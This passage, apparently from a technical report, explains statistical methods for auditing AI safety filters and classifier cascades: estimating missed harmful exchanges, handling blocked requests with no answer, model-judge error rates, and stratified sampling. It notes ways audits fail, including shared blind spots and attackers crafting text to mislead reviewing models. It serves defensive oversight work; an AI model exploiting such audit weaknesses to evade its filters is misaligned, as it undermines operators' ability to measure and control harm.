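A filter's auditor can usually avoid the assumption by drawing accepted cases at random. Doctors need a good reason to put a healthy-looking patient through an invasive examination, but reading a logged conversation does the user no physical harm. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) uses random sampling to check algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read the charts of all the patients the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the rest, and each sampled chart is weighted by the number of patients it represents. The investigators set the chance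 of selection themselves, so they don't have to guess why somebody checked one chart and not another. In simulations, this removed much of the bias that came from pooling. The method assumes that the reviewers are always right.

It also can't make up for a small number of misses. In the worked example, about 82% of random 1% samples would contain none of the 20 misses, which would put estimated recall at 100%. A sample with one miss would give 80 / 180, or 44%. The 80% comes from expected counts, and no single audit of this size could produce it. When reviewers find no misses, Tang and colleagues use an exact upper limit. By their formula, the accepted cases could still contain about 366 misses at the 95% confidence level, so recall could be as low as 18%.

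Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much a single case can change corrected recall. In their invented cancer study of 500 patients, the correction lowers recall from 91% to 57%, based on five misses among 40 checked negatives. With two misses, the corrected recall would be 77%, and with one, 87%. They also examined a real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which found no misses and reported a corrected recall of 100%. A single miss would have lowered that figure to 70%.

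### Accepted at stage one, or escalated and then accepted

In a cascade, the miss rate can differ greatly between cases accepted at stage one and cases accepted after escalation. In the first section's invented cascade of a million exchanges, the miss rate was about one in 63,000 at stage one (15 misses) and one in 11,000 at stage two (five misses).

Sampling only the escalated acceptances can make the recall estimate too high or too low. An operator might prefer to sample only these because there are fewer of them, they look more suspicious, and the log holds a score from both stages. True recall here is 80%. If the operator counts the five misses at stage two as all the misses, estimated recall is 80 / 85, or 94%. If the operator applies the stage-two miss rate to all 999,500 accepted exchanges, the estimate is about 92 misses and a recall of 47%.

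The auditor therefore needs a sample from each group:

recall = X / (X + M₁ + M₂)

where X is the number of harmful cases rejected, M₁ the estimated misses at stage one and M₂ the estimated misses at stage two. If reviewers check 1% of the acceptances at stage one and 10% of those at stage two, a miss they find at stage one counts as 100 and a miss at stage two as 10. Day and colleagues extend the Begg and Greenes correction in much the same way. They sort the men by their combination of results on the three tests, which makes eight groups, and estimate the share with cancer in each group separately.

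A single random sample of all accepted cases would also give an unbiased estimate of the total number of misses. But about 95% of the sample would come from stage one, so it would contain few escalated cases and give a poor estimate of the number of misses at stage two.

### The unseen answer to a blocked request

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer can tell whether a rejected case was harmful. But if the filter blocks the user's message, the model never writes an answer. The reviewer can read a question about insecticides and nerve agents but can't tell whether the model would have answered with a chemistry lesson or instructions for making a weapon.

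This matters because the model may handle a dangerous request safely without the filter, as ChatGPT agent did with 87.9% of the red-teamers' prompts. Suppose the model would safely handle the same share of the 100 dangerous requests in the worked example. Then about 10 of the 80 requests that the filter rejected would have led to a dangerous answer, and two or three of the 20 that it accepted did. Recall is therefore 80% whether the auditor counts dangerous requests or dangerous answers.

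The audit goes wrong if the auditor judges rejected cases by the request and accepted cases by the answer. This is a natural choice, since rejected cases have no answer, but recall would then be 80 / 82.4, or 97%, even if the auditor had checked every case.

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this kind of gap in 2017 as the problem of selective labels, where a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The usual example is bail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that a court can see whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge released that defendant. Verification bias is easier to deal with because a reviewer can still find the facts about an unchecked accepted case in the log, but can't find an answer that the model never wrote.

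One way to fill the gap would be to compare rejected cases with similar accepted ones. This is risky when the decisions were made by judges, who may see things that the records leave out. Two defendants who look the same on paper may have looked quite different in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out this difficulty formally. The problem is smaller for an automatic filter, because the operator can store everything that went into its decision.

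The comparison also fails because it assumes that every kind of case has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says this assumption is rarely reasonable for human decisions, because people never release the cases that seem obvious to them. A filter with a fixed threshold rejects everything above it, so no accepted cases have the same scores as the rejected ones.

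### Ways to recover the missing answer

The easiest remedy is to judge the request alone. Reviewers can do this for every rejected case, and nobody has to produce anything dangerous. It works well when the rules forbid the request whatever the answer. When a request is ambiguous, the reviewer has to guess what the model would have written. An auditor who chooses this method should judge accepted cases the same way, at least when calculating recall.

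The operator can also generate the answer in isolation by running the blocked request through the same model with the filter off and showing the result only to reviewers. This is a fair reconstruction only if the model version, settings and earlier conversation all match. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so one safe answer doesn't prove much, and it is better to generate several. The method can't show what the user would have asked next. For an agent that browses the web, the operator would also have to simulate the websites. The operator also has to keep the resulting collection of dangerous answers secure.

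A shadow deployment records the real answer and the user's follow-up questions, but users also receive whatever the new filter would have stopped. It is a good way to test a new filter while an older one still protects users, but it can't recover the answers that the older filter blocks.

When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic has a less capable model answer it, but this doesn't solve the problem either. It shows how the user responds to an answer, but not what Fable would have written.

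### Releasing a random share of rejections

Companies that fight payment fraud have used a more direct method. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes how the payments company Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments its fraud model would otherwise block. If the cardholder later disputes the payment as fraud, Stripe learns that the model was right.

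Manapat explains the method with invented figures. Out of a million payments, the model scores 900,000 below the blocking threshold and 100,000 above it. Stripe allows all the low-scoring payments, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. It also releases 5% of the high-scoring ones, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the model would have caught about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments. Its recall is 0.89 and its precision is 0.80.

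Stripe did this to get better training data as well as to measure errors. If a company retrains its model only on the payments it allowed, the training data will include little of the fraud that the old model blocked. The new model will then be biased towards the fraud that the old one let through, as Manapat wrote in the abstract of another talk with the same title.

A flat 5% release rate wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release. When Stripe began to track its precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could make the figures jump as it entered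 or left the window. Manapat also warns that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Those attempts aren't independent, so the company should release or block the whole session.

The method suits payment fraud because the damage is limited and mostly financial. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud the company deliberately lets through. An operator whose filter blocks crude language might similarly accept the limited harm of letting some of it through.

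Nobody can set such a budget for help with biological or chemical weapons. One released answer could contribute to many deaths, and the people at risk would have had no say in the experiment. In the invented cascade, releasing 5% of rejected exchanges would let through 25 of every million exchanges, about four of them harmful.

Attackers could also exploit it. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, someone who sends the same blocked request 14 times has about an even chance of getting it through at least once. Releasing or blocking whole sessions would help only until the attacker opened a new one.

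The operator would gain little in return. Stripe learns whether a released payment was fraudulent because cardholders complain, usually within about two months, but users who get help with a weapon don't report it. A reviewer would still have to judge the answer, and could do that just as well if it were generated in isolation.

Lowering the release rate for the highest scores, as Stripe does, still leaves some chance that a very dangerous answer gets out, so the operator has to set the rate for the most dangerous categories to zero. Weighting cannot then make up for the missing cases, because there are no released cases to weight. The evidence has to come from the requests themselves or from answers generated in isolation.

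## Deciding what the correct decision was

A person or a model has to apply a set of rules to decide whether the filter was right about a logged conversation or an answer generated in isolation. That decision is the reference label, and it can change if the rules change or if the person or model reviews different material.

### The policy and the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues, writing about social media, count a decision as wrong if it departs from the platform's own written policy, frozen for the period under audit, given the same evidence and the same bar for acting. Without the freeze, an audit can count a decision as an error even though it followed the rules in force. If an operator tightens its rules in June and reviewers apply the new rules to exchanges from May, they will count some decisions as misses that were correct at the time.

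The correct decision also depends on the evidence considered. Suppose a user spreads a dangerous project over five conversations, each harmless on its own. A reviewer who reads the whole account history sees the project, but the filter processed one conversation at a time. All five acceptances were correct given the filter's evidence, but incorrect given the full history, because the user got dangerous help. Both labels are useful, and a reviewer can give both by judging the single conversation first, recording the answer, and only then opening the history. If the two labels differ, the filter needs more context, and retraining it on single conversations won't help.

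Faults in the policy also need a separate label. A policy might allow general explanations of how insecticides kill insects, and a chemist might think that one of those explanations reveals too much. The filter followed the policy when it allowed that explanation, so the decision is not a miss, and moving a threshold is the wrong fix. But reviewers who only apply the policy will never discover that it is too loose. The review form can include one question about whether the decision followed the policy and another about whether the policy gave a sensible result.

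Wei and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act does not specify the ground truth against which platforms should measure "accuracy". The Act's definition of content moderation covers both illegal content and content that breaks a platform's own terms. Removing a lawful post that breaks the terms would therefore count as correct if the standard is the platform's terms, but as an error if the standard is the law.

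The standard can change between stages of the same cascade. OpenAI's tests of the ChatGPT agent filter counted a stage-one decision as an error if it disagreed with a synthetic label, and a stage-two decision as an error if it disagreed with a biology expert.

### Experts, annotators, models and panels

Domain experts are the obvious choice for questions about pathogens or nerve agents, but they are slow. If an expert took five minutes per case (an invented figure), 100,000 cases would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Trained annotators cost less and can apply a clear policy, but they may not recognise a dangerous step in a laboratory procedure. Models are far cheaper. Even in 2023, *JudgeLM* estimated that 100,000 judgments by GPT-4 would cost about $4,000, or four cents each.

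On at least some tests, model judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges and three people scored the severity of 80 examples from 1 to 5. When they scored a model's reasoning, a model judge and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time.

Raw agreement is a poor guide when most cases have the same label, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

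kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two model judges in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) agreed on 95.2% of responses, but their kappa for unsafe responses was only 0.67. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. The share of harmless cases is much higher in filter traffic, so a reviewer who called everything harmless would be right almost every time but have a kappa of 0.

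Agreement also depends on the subject. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two domain experts judged 100 counselling dialogues without seeing the model's labels. The model agreed with them 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Dual-use chemistry is probably closer to financial advice, because the danger lies in technical details.

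Two judges can agree with human labels at similar rates but make opposite mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025) checked a model judge against human labels on 500 responses and found 90.8% agreement. The judge missed only three of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, often because it reacted to an alarming topic rather than the content. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge agreed with human labels on 86.7% of 270 responses, with 26 misses and about ten false alarms. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten, but 9.6% is 26 divided by all 270 responses, not by the number of violations. The reported precision implies about 195 violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

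The two safety experts behind those 270 labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, so the reference was uncertain. An audit needs a rule for settling such disagreements, such as a third expert's vote, set before anyone sees the results.

A panel's majority vote can correct individual mistakes. If three reviewers each err on 10% of cases independently, their majority errs on only 2.8%, but it still errs on 10% if they all err on the same cases. Published results vary widely. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models matched the majority of three annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses, with a kappa of 0.82, close to the annotators' own 0.84. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a panel of three models, two of them small, was unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, whereas three coin tosses all match 25% of the time. That comparison assumes two possible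 answers, and some of the panel's scoring rules may have allowed more, but a majority vote from a panel that agrees so rarely is still weak evidence.

### When false alarms outnumber the misses

None of these tests shows how a reviewer would perform on accepted traffic, where almost everything is harmless. Two rates describe the reviewer's errors: sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it labels harmless. Suppose one case in 100,000 is harmful, and a model judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of 100,000 cases it flags, on average:

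- 0.9 harmful cases (90% of 1)
- 100 harmless cases (0.1% of 99,999)

That makes about 101 flags, of which fewer than 1% are correct. The *SARSteer* judge had a specificity of about 86%, which would produce nearly 14,000 flags.

The judge's errors severely distort an audit. The first section's invented cascade rejected 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges in a million, so its recall was 80%. If this judge labelled all million exchanges, it would label about 72 of the rejected exchanges and about 1,017 of the accepted ones as harmful. Estimated recall would be under 7%, and nearly all the apparent misses would be harmless exchanges.

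If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can remove the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the judge caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

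Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.00100899. The numerator is 0.00000899 and the denominator is 0.899, so the formula gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000, which is the correct value.

But the numerator is a tiny difference between two much larger numbers, so an error of 0.0001 in the assumed specificity moves the estimate by about eleven times the true rate. If the true specificity is 0.9990 and the auditor assumes 0.9991, the estimate becomes about 12.1 harmful cases per 100,000. If the auditor assumes 0.9989, the estimate is about −10.1, which is impossible.

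Measuring specificity that precisely would be too expensive. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, experts would have to label about 49 million harmless cases to reduce the standard error from this source to half the true rate. They could get the same precision by labelling about 400,000 cases from the traffic directly.

Lee and colleagues also calculate when corrected model labels are better than expert labels alone, assuming that model labels are free and unlimited. If the judge correctly labels 99% of harmful cases and 99% of harmless ones, the corrected labels are better only when the harmful share is between roughly 1% and 99%. If the judge is right 99.9% of the time, the range starts at about 0.1%, so harm has to be at least about as common as the judge's mistakes.

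Rejected cases can meet that condition. In the invented cascade, 16% of them are harmful, and the same small mistake about specificity would hardly change the estimate. The accepted cases are the difficulty, and an obvious remedy is to have an expert review every flagged one. That is a manageable load of about 101 cases per 100,000, and the expert would remove the false alarms.

### Re-judging only the disagreements

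When the filter flags a case that the first reviewer accepted, the two disagree. Sending these cases to an expert is a good way to find misses. But if the auditor re-judges only the disagreements and assumes that the two were right wherever they agreed, the filter's calculated error rates will be misleading.

Medical laboratories have long used this practice, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, and use a third test only where the first two disagree. According to *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, the resulting bias usually makes the new test look better than it is.

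The next table shows why, using invented numbers for 1,000 escalated exchanges. It assumes that the expert who gives the second review is always right.

| Filter | First reviewer | Really harmful | Really harmless | Second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Harmful | 75 | 45 | No |
| Rejected | Harmless | 5 | 45 | Yes |
| Accepted | Harmful | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Accepted | Harmless | 15 | 795 | No |

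The filter rejected 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so its true recall on this group is 80%. It rejected 170 exchanges in all, so its true precision is 47%. With the first reviewer's labels as the reference, recall is 120 / 140, or 86%, and precision is 120 / 170, or 71%.

The expert then corrects all 70 disagreements without error. Recall rises to 125 / 130, or 96%, and precision to 125 / 170, or 74%, but both figures are now further from the truth. The expert never examined the exchanges on which the filter and the reference agreed, so the 45 harmless exchanges that both had called harmful still count as correct rejections, and the 15 harmful exchanges that both had let pass still count as correct acceptances. Because only disagreements are re-judged, the review can only increase the filter's agreement with the reference.

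The US Food and Drug Administration warns companies in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* that discrepant resolution is an inappropriate practice, but laboratories still use it. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, investigators followed up 62 disagreements, left 34 unresolved, and reported that agreement on positive results had improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled the same problem better. Its investigators looked into the disagreements and published their findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

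A sound second review also covers a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to Meier in 1998 and adds a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the results. In the table, the expert could re-judge all 70 disagreements and a random third of the agreements in each row (40 from the first and 270 from the last), reading 380 exchanges instead of 1,000. On average, the sample would contain 15 of the 45 harmless exchanges that both called harmful and five of the 15 harmful ones that both let pass. Counting each sampled agreement three times restores the 45 and the 15 and returns recall to 80%.

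An auditor who lacks the resources for this should use more modest terms. When no true standard exists, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers "positive and negative agreement" to "sensitivity and specificity". A filter that agrees with a model judge on 95% of the cases the judge called harmful has 95% positive agreement with that judge, but its recall could be higher or lower.

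### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

A model can label everything and an expert can label only a little, so it makes sense to combine the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a method that needs no assumptions about how good the model is. To estimate the harmful share in a body of traffic, the auditor does the following:

1. A model labels every case.
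2. Experts label a random sample of the same cases.
3. In the sample, the auditor subtracts the share that the experts called harmful from the share that the model called harmful. This is the model's average error.
4. The auditor subtracts that error from the share that the model called harmful in the rest of the traffic.

Say there are 50,000 borderline exchanges, and experts label a random sample of 1,000. In the sample, the model flags 78 exchanges and the experts find 50 harmful, so the model overstates the harmful share by 2.8 percentage points. The model flags 8.0% of the other 49,000. Subtracting the 2.8 points gives an estimated harmful share of 5.2%.

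The experts' labels alone would have given an estimate of 5.0%. The model's labels help show whether the sample was typical. The model flagged 7.8% of the sample and 8.0% of the rest, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too few harmful exchanges. Correcting for this raises the estimate above 5.0%.

This makes the estimate more precise only if the model's labels match the experts' closely enough. Suppose that 45 of the model's 78 flags were right, so it missed five of the 50 harmful exchanges. The 49,000 extra labels would then reduce the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, only slightly, from 0.69 percentage points with the experts' labels alone to about 0.62.

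A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's labels a weight, λ, between ignoring them and trusting them fully:

estimate = experts' share in sample + λ × (model's share in the rest − model's share in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the expert labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best weight. In the example, that weight is about 0.56, which lowers the standard error to 0.49 points. Reaching the same standard error with expert labels alone would have taken about 1,940 of them. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the model is biased.

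The method depends on three conditions, though. The experts' labels have to be right, because the method treats them as the truth. The sample they label has to be random, or the model's average error in the sample won't match its average error elsewhere. And the model can't have been trained on those labels, because it would then make fewer mistakes in the sample than in the rest of the traffic.

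Rare harm is a problem here too. Suppose the judge from the earlier example is used where one case in 100,000 is harmful, with 1,000 expert labels. The expert labels alone give a standard error about ten times the true rate. Trusting the model fully (λ = 1) makes the standard error ten times larger, about 0.1 percentage points. The best weight is about 0.009, which nearly discards the model's labels. To benefit from them when harm is this rare, the auditor has to give flagged cases a much higher chance of expert review than unflagged ones and weight the results to correct for the unequal chances.

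Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when experts label a random part of the traffic. Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works if harm is more common in the expert-labelled set than in the traffic, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This would let an operator calibrate a judge once, on a set with plenty of harmful cases, and reuse the result.

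It is risky to assume that a judge's error rates stay the same across different sets of cases. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers to exam questions and measured their quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler used the same calibration for both models, the comparison could favour the wrong model with high confidence. An operator that changes its chatbot, or compares an old filter with a new one, could make the same mistake. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let them differ between groups of cases.

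Harmful cases that got past the filter are often well disguised, so a judge calibrated on a general collection of harmful cases may be much worse at recognising them than at recognising the cases in that collection.

### Blind review and shared blind spots

A reviewer who knows that the filter rejected an exchange may look harder for something wrong with it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching guide for medicine, includes a check on whether the people who established the true diagnosis were blinded to the test result. *SARSteer* hid the model judge's label from its annotators, as well as which model wrote each response and which defence that model was using.

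Reviewers in a filter audit may be able to infer the filter's decision even when its scores are hidden. An answer that breaks off mid-sentence shows that the filter stopped it. A separate queue for rejected cases, or a notice that another model took over, also reveals the decision. The operator can mix the queues and remove the notices. It could also cut some accepted exchanges short at similar points, so that a broken-off answer no longer reliably indicates a rejection. Shadow deployment largely avoids the problem because the filter under test doesn't interrupt anything.

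Blinding does not prevent mistakes that the filter and the reviewer make for the same reason. Both may have learned from the same labelled examples or misread the policy in the same way. Suppose that in the invented cascade the reviewer recognises 90% of the 80 harmful exchanges that the filter rejected, and experts have removed all the reviewer's false alarms. If the reviewer also recognises 90% of the 20 harmful exchanges that the filter missed, its lapses cancel out and estimated recall is 72 / (72 + 18), which equals the true 80%. If it recognises only 30% of the misses, because the same disguises fool it, the estimate rises to 72 / (72 + 6), or about 92%.

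A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the 92%. As Agarwal and colleagues note, a confidence interval covers only sampling variation, so an audit with shared blind spots gives wrong results without any sign of error. Tuning the filter against a known audit set has the same effect, since the filter then does well on the audit without doing better on real traffic.

It is easy to overlook a common origin between a reviewing model and the model it reviews. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 test items for code quality, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. Every agent and every judge in the study came from one family of models. The paper lists both facts as limitations. If the classifier that labelled the probe's training data also served as the reviewer in an audit of Anthropic's cascade, it might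 well approve mistakes that the probe had learned from those labels.

A reviewer from another developer, or an outside specialist who never worked with the operator's training data, is less likely to share the filter's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using varied reviewers, test sets built to cause failures, and new test cases that nobody has tuned against, but they warn that these measures only reduce the problem. An attacker can also write text to mislead a reviewing model, while people tend to overlook targets they rarely see.

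The random sample of agreements is especially useful for finding blind spots that the filter and the usual reviewer share. If an outside specialist finds harmful exchanges among those that the filter accepted and the reviewer called harmless, the auditor has direct evidence of such a blind spot and can estimate its size. But if the specialist works from the same policy, a misreading of it that all three share will still go unnoticed.

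## Sampling designs for estimating the errors

After settling how reviewers will label cases, an auditor has to decide which cases they label. Expert time is limited, and a good choice of cases can halve the number of labels an audit needs. Each design in this section estimates the number of misses among the accepted cases. The calculations assume that the reviewers are always right, to keep sampling error separate from labelling error.

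### Simple random sampling

In the simplest design, every accepted case has the same chance of selection. If the filter accepted N cases and reviewers find m misses among n of them, then

estimated misses = N × m / n

This estimate is unbiased, which means that if the auditor could repeat the draw many times, the results would average out to the true number. A single draw can still be far off. The standard error of the estimated miss rate is

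√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true miss rate. When misses are rare, the standard error has to be small compared with p, and that takes a lot of labels. Wei and colleagues calculate how many it takes to get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence. The answer is 865 labels if one case in 10 is a miss, 9,508 if it is one in 100, and 95,941 if it is one in 1,000. Getting within 10% takes four times as many.

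### Sorting the cases into strata

The auditor can often do better by sorting the accepted cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The two routes to acceptance in a cascade are natural strata, and the auditor can split each of them further by the filter's score. If stratum h contains Nₕ cases and reviewers find mₕ misses among the nₕ they read, then

estimated misses = sum over all strata of (Nₕ × mₕ / nₕ)

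Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance of such an estimate, which is the square of its standard error. For the number of misses, it is

variance = sum over all strata of (Nₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ² / nₕ)

where Sₕ is the standard deviation within the stratum, roughly √(pₕ × (1 − pₕ)). The term (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) falls to zero when reviewers have read the whole stratum, since there is then nothing left to estimate. Wei and colleagues print this term squared, which looks like a slip. It makes almost no difference in a large stratum, but if reviewers had read half of a small one, the squared version would halve the variance.

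The strata and the number of labels in each affect only the precision of the estimate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimate stays unbiased for any strata and any allocation of labels, provided that every stratum gets at least one. An auditor can therefore sort cases with a crude or even unfair scoring model, and at worst will waste labels. The estimate becomes biased if reviewers swap dull cases for interesting ones, or if the auditor leaves a stratum unsampled or pools the samples without weighting them.

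### Dividing the labels among the strata

Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. The allocation with the smallest variance, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, makes

nₕ proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if its cases are a mixture of misses and correct acceptances. Where cases in some strata take longer to review, Morikawa and colleagues also divide each stratum's weight by the square root of its review time per case, so a stratum whose cases take four times as long gets half the weight.

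*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for what a poor split costs:

variance / smallest possible variance = sum over all strata of ((best share of labels)² / actual share)

Suppose the best split of labels between two strata is 70% and 30%. An equal split raises the variance by only 16%, but giving the second stratum 1% of the labels makes it more than nine times as large. So a rough allocation is usually good enough, as long as no stratum gets far too few labels.

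When misses are rare everywhere, Sₕ is close to √pₕ, and the benefit of strata under Neyman's allocation depends only on where the misses are:

labels needed, compared with simple random sampling = (sum over all strata of √(share of accepted cases × share of misses))²

If a tenth of the accepted cases contains 90% of the misses, this comes to (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36, so the auditor needs about a third as many labels. If every stratum has the same miss rate, it comes to 1, and stratifying saves no labels. Proportional allocation also saves almost no labels when misses are rare in every stratum, because it draws nearly the same mixture of cases as a simple random sample.

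### The comment-filter simulation

Wei and colleagues tried these designs on CivilComments, an archive of comments from news sites. At least ten people had judged each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them said it was. The researchers set aside 100,000 comments for training and used the rest of the 1.7 million as traffic. About 100,000 comments, or 5.9%, were toxic.

The filter removed any comment that contained one of ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic, so its precision was 58%. Its recall was 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94.1%. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic.

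The task was to estimate that 4.1% to within 20%, which would place recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. The researchers trained a small language model, Roberta, to score comments for toxicity and sorted the remaining comments into bins by score. They labelled a small pilot sample in each bin, used it to estimate Sₕ, and applied Neyman's rule to decide how many more comments to label there. The table shows how many labels each design needed on average.

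| Design | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 2,247 | 8,986 |
| Word-based classifier, 8 bins, 50 pilot labels per bin | 1,242 | 4,965 |
| Roberta, 8 bins, 50 pilot labels per bin | 940 | 3,758 |
| Roberta, ideal bins and ideal allocation | 353 | 1,410 |

The researchers describe the saving as up to half, but with Roberta and eight bins it was 58%. The design in the last row requires knowing all the labels in advance, so no real auditor could use it, but it suggests that better bins could save a good deal more.

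They advise using bins with equal numbers of comments, not equal ranges of scores, and using pilots to set the allocation instead of dividing the labels equally. Choosing the number of pilots takes some judgment. With 32 bins, 50 pilots per bin would take 1,600 labels, more than the whole eight-bin design needed. If violations are rare or the target is strict, a larger pilot is less wasteful because the audit will need those labels anyway. Extra bins don't help then, because each bin has fewer pilots for estimating Sₕ.

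The savings were smaller on unfamiliar material. The researchers trained Roberta on personal attacks in one Reddit forum, used it to sort comments from six others, and estimated that stratification would save 15% to 42% of the labels.

### Pilots that mislead

At a toxicity rate of 4.1%, a pilot of 50 comments contains about two toxic ones on average. If only one comment in 1,000 is a miss, 95% of pilots that size contain no misses. When a pilot contains none, the estimated Sₕ is zero, and Neyman's rule gives that stratum no further labels. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless comment to every pilot. This keeps every stratum in the sample, but if none of the pilots contains a real violation, the estimated Sₕ is the same in every stratum and the rule reduces to proportional allocation.

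Morikawa and colleagues measured how much error very small pilots can cause. In a simulation with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%, a two-stage design that relied on its pilot's estimates had 4 to 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal Neyman allocation. The error under equal allocation was at most 1.5 times the ideal. On CivilComments, the two-stage design's disadvantage grew from 1.3 times at 100 labels to nearly 16 times at 2,000, probably because the extra labels went to other strata and left unchanged the error from a stratum that had received too few.

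Their own method chooses labels one at a time. Before each choice, it draws a random plausible value of Sₕ for every stratum, given the labels so far, and picks the stratum where another label would reduce the variance most. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible values, so the method sometimes draws a high one and labels another item from that stratum. On CivilComments, the method stayed within about 8% of the ideal allocation.

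*Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), on checking medical records in rounds, also warns that early estimates of Sₕ are volatile and that a stratum's next sample can shrink to zero. A minimum number of labels per stratum guards against this. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimums because a small group of cases can matter a great deal for safety even if it hardly affects the average.

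A pilot can also bias the estimate. Suppose that 1% of the cases in a stratum are misses and the auditor labels 100 cases as a pilot. If the pilot contains no misses, the auditor stops. Otherwise, the auditor labels 900 more and pools all 1,000. The estimated miss rate then averages 0.67% instead of 1%, because further labels dilute a pilot rate that is too high by chance but never correct a pilot rate of zero. This makes the recall estimate too high. The auditor can avoid the bias by using the pilot only for planning and estimating the rate from later labels, with at least some in every stratum, or by basing the allocation on last month's audit.

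### A separate chance for each case

Instead of treating everything in a stratum alike, the auditor can give each case its own chance of selection, called its inclusion probability. A case that scored just below the filter's threshold might have a chance of one in two, and a recipe for soup one in 1,000. The estimator for this design is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952:

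estimated misses = sum over the sampled misses of (1 / inclusion probability)

Stripe uses the same weights for the payments it releases. The stratified estimator is a special case in which the inclusion probability is nₕ/Nₕ. The weighted estimate is unbiased if every possible miss has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance exactly. It remains unbiased even if the scores used to set those chances are wrong, but bad scores make it less precise.

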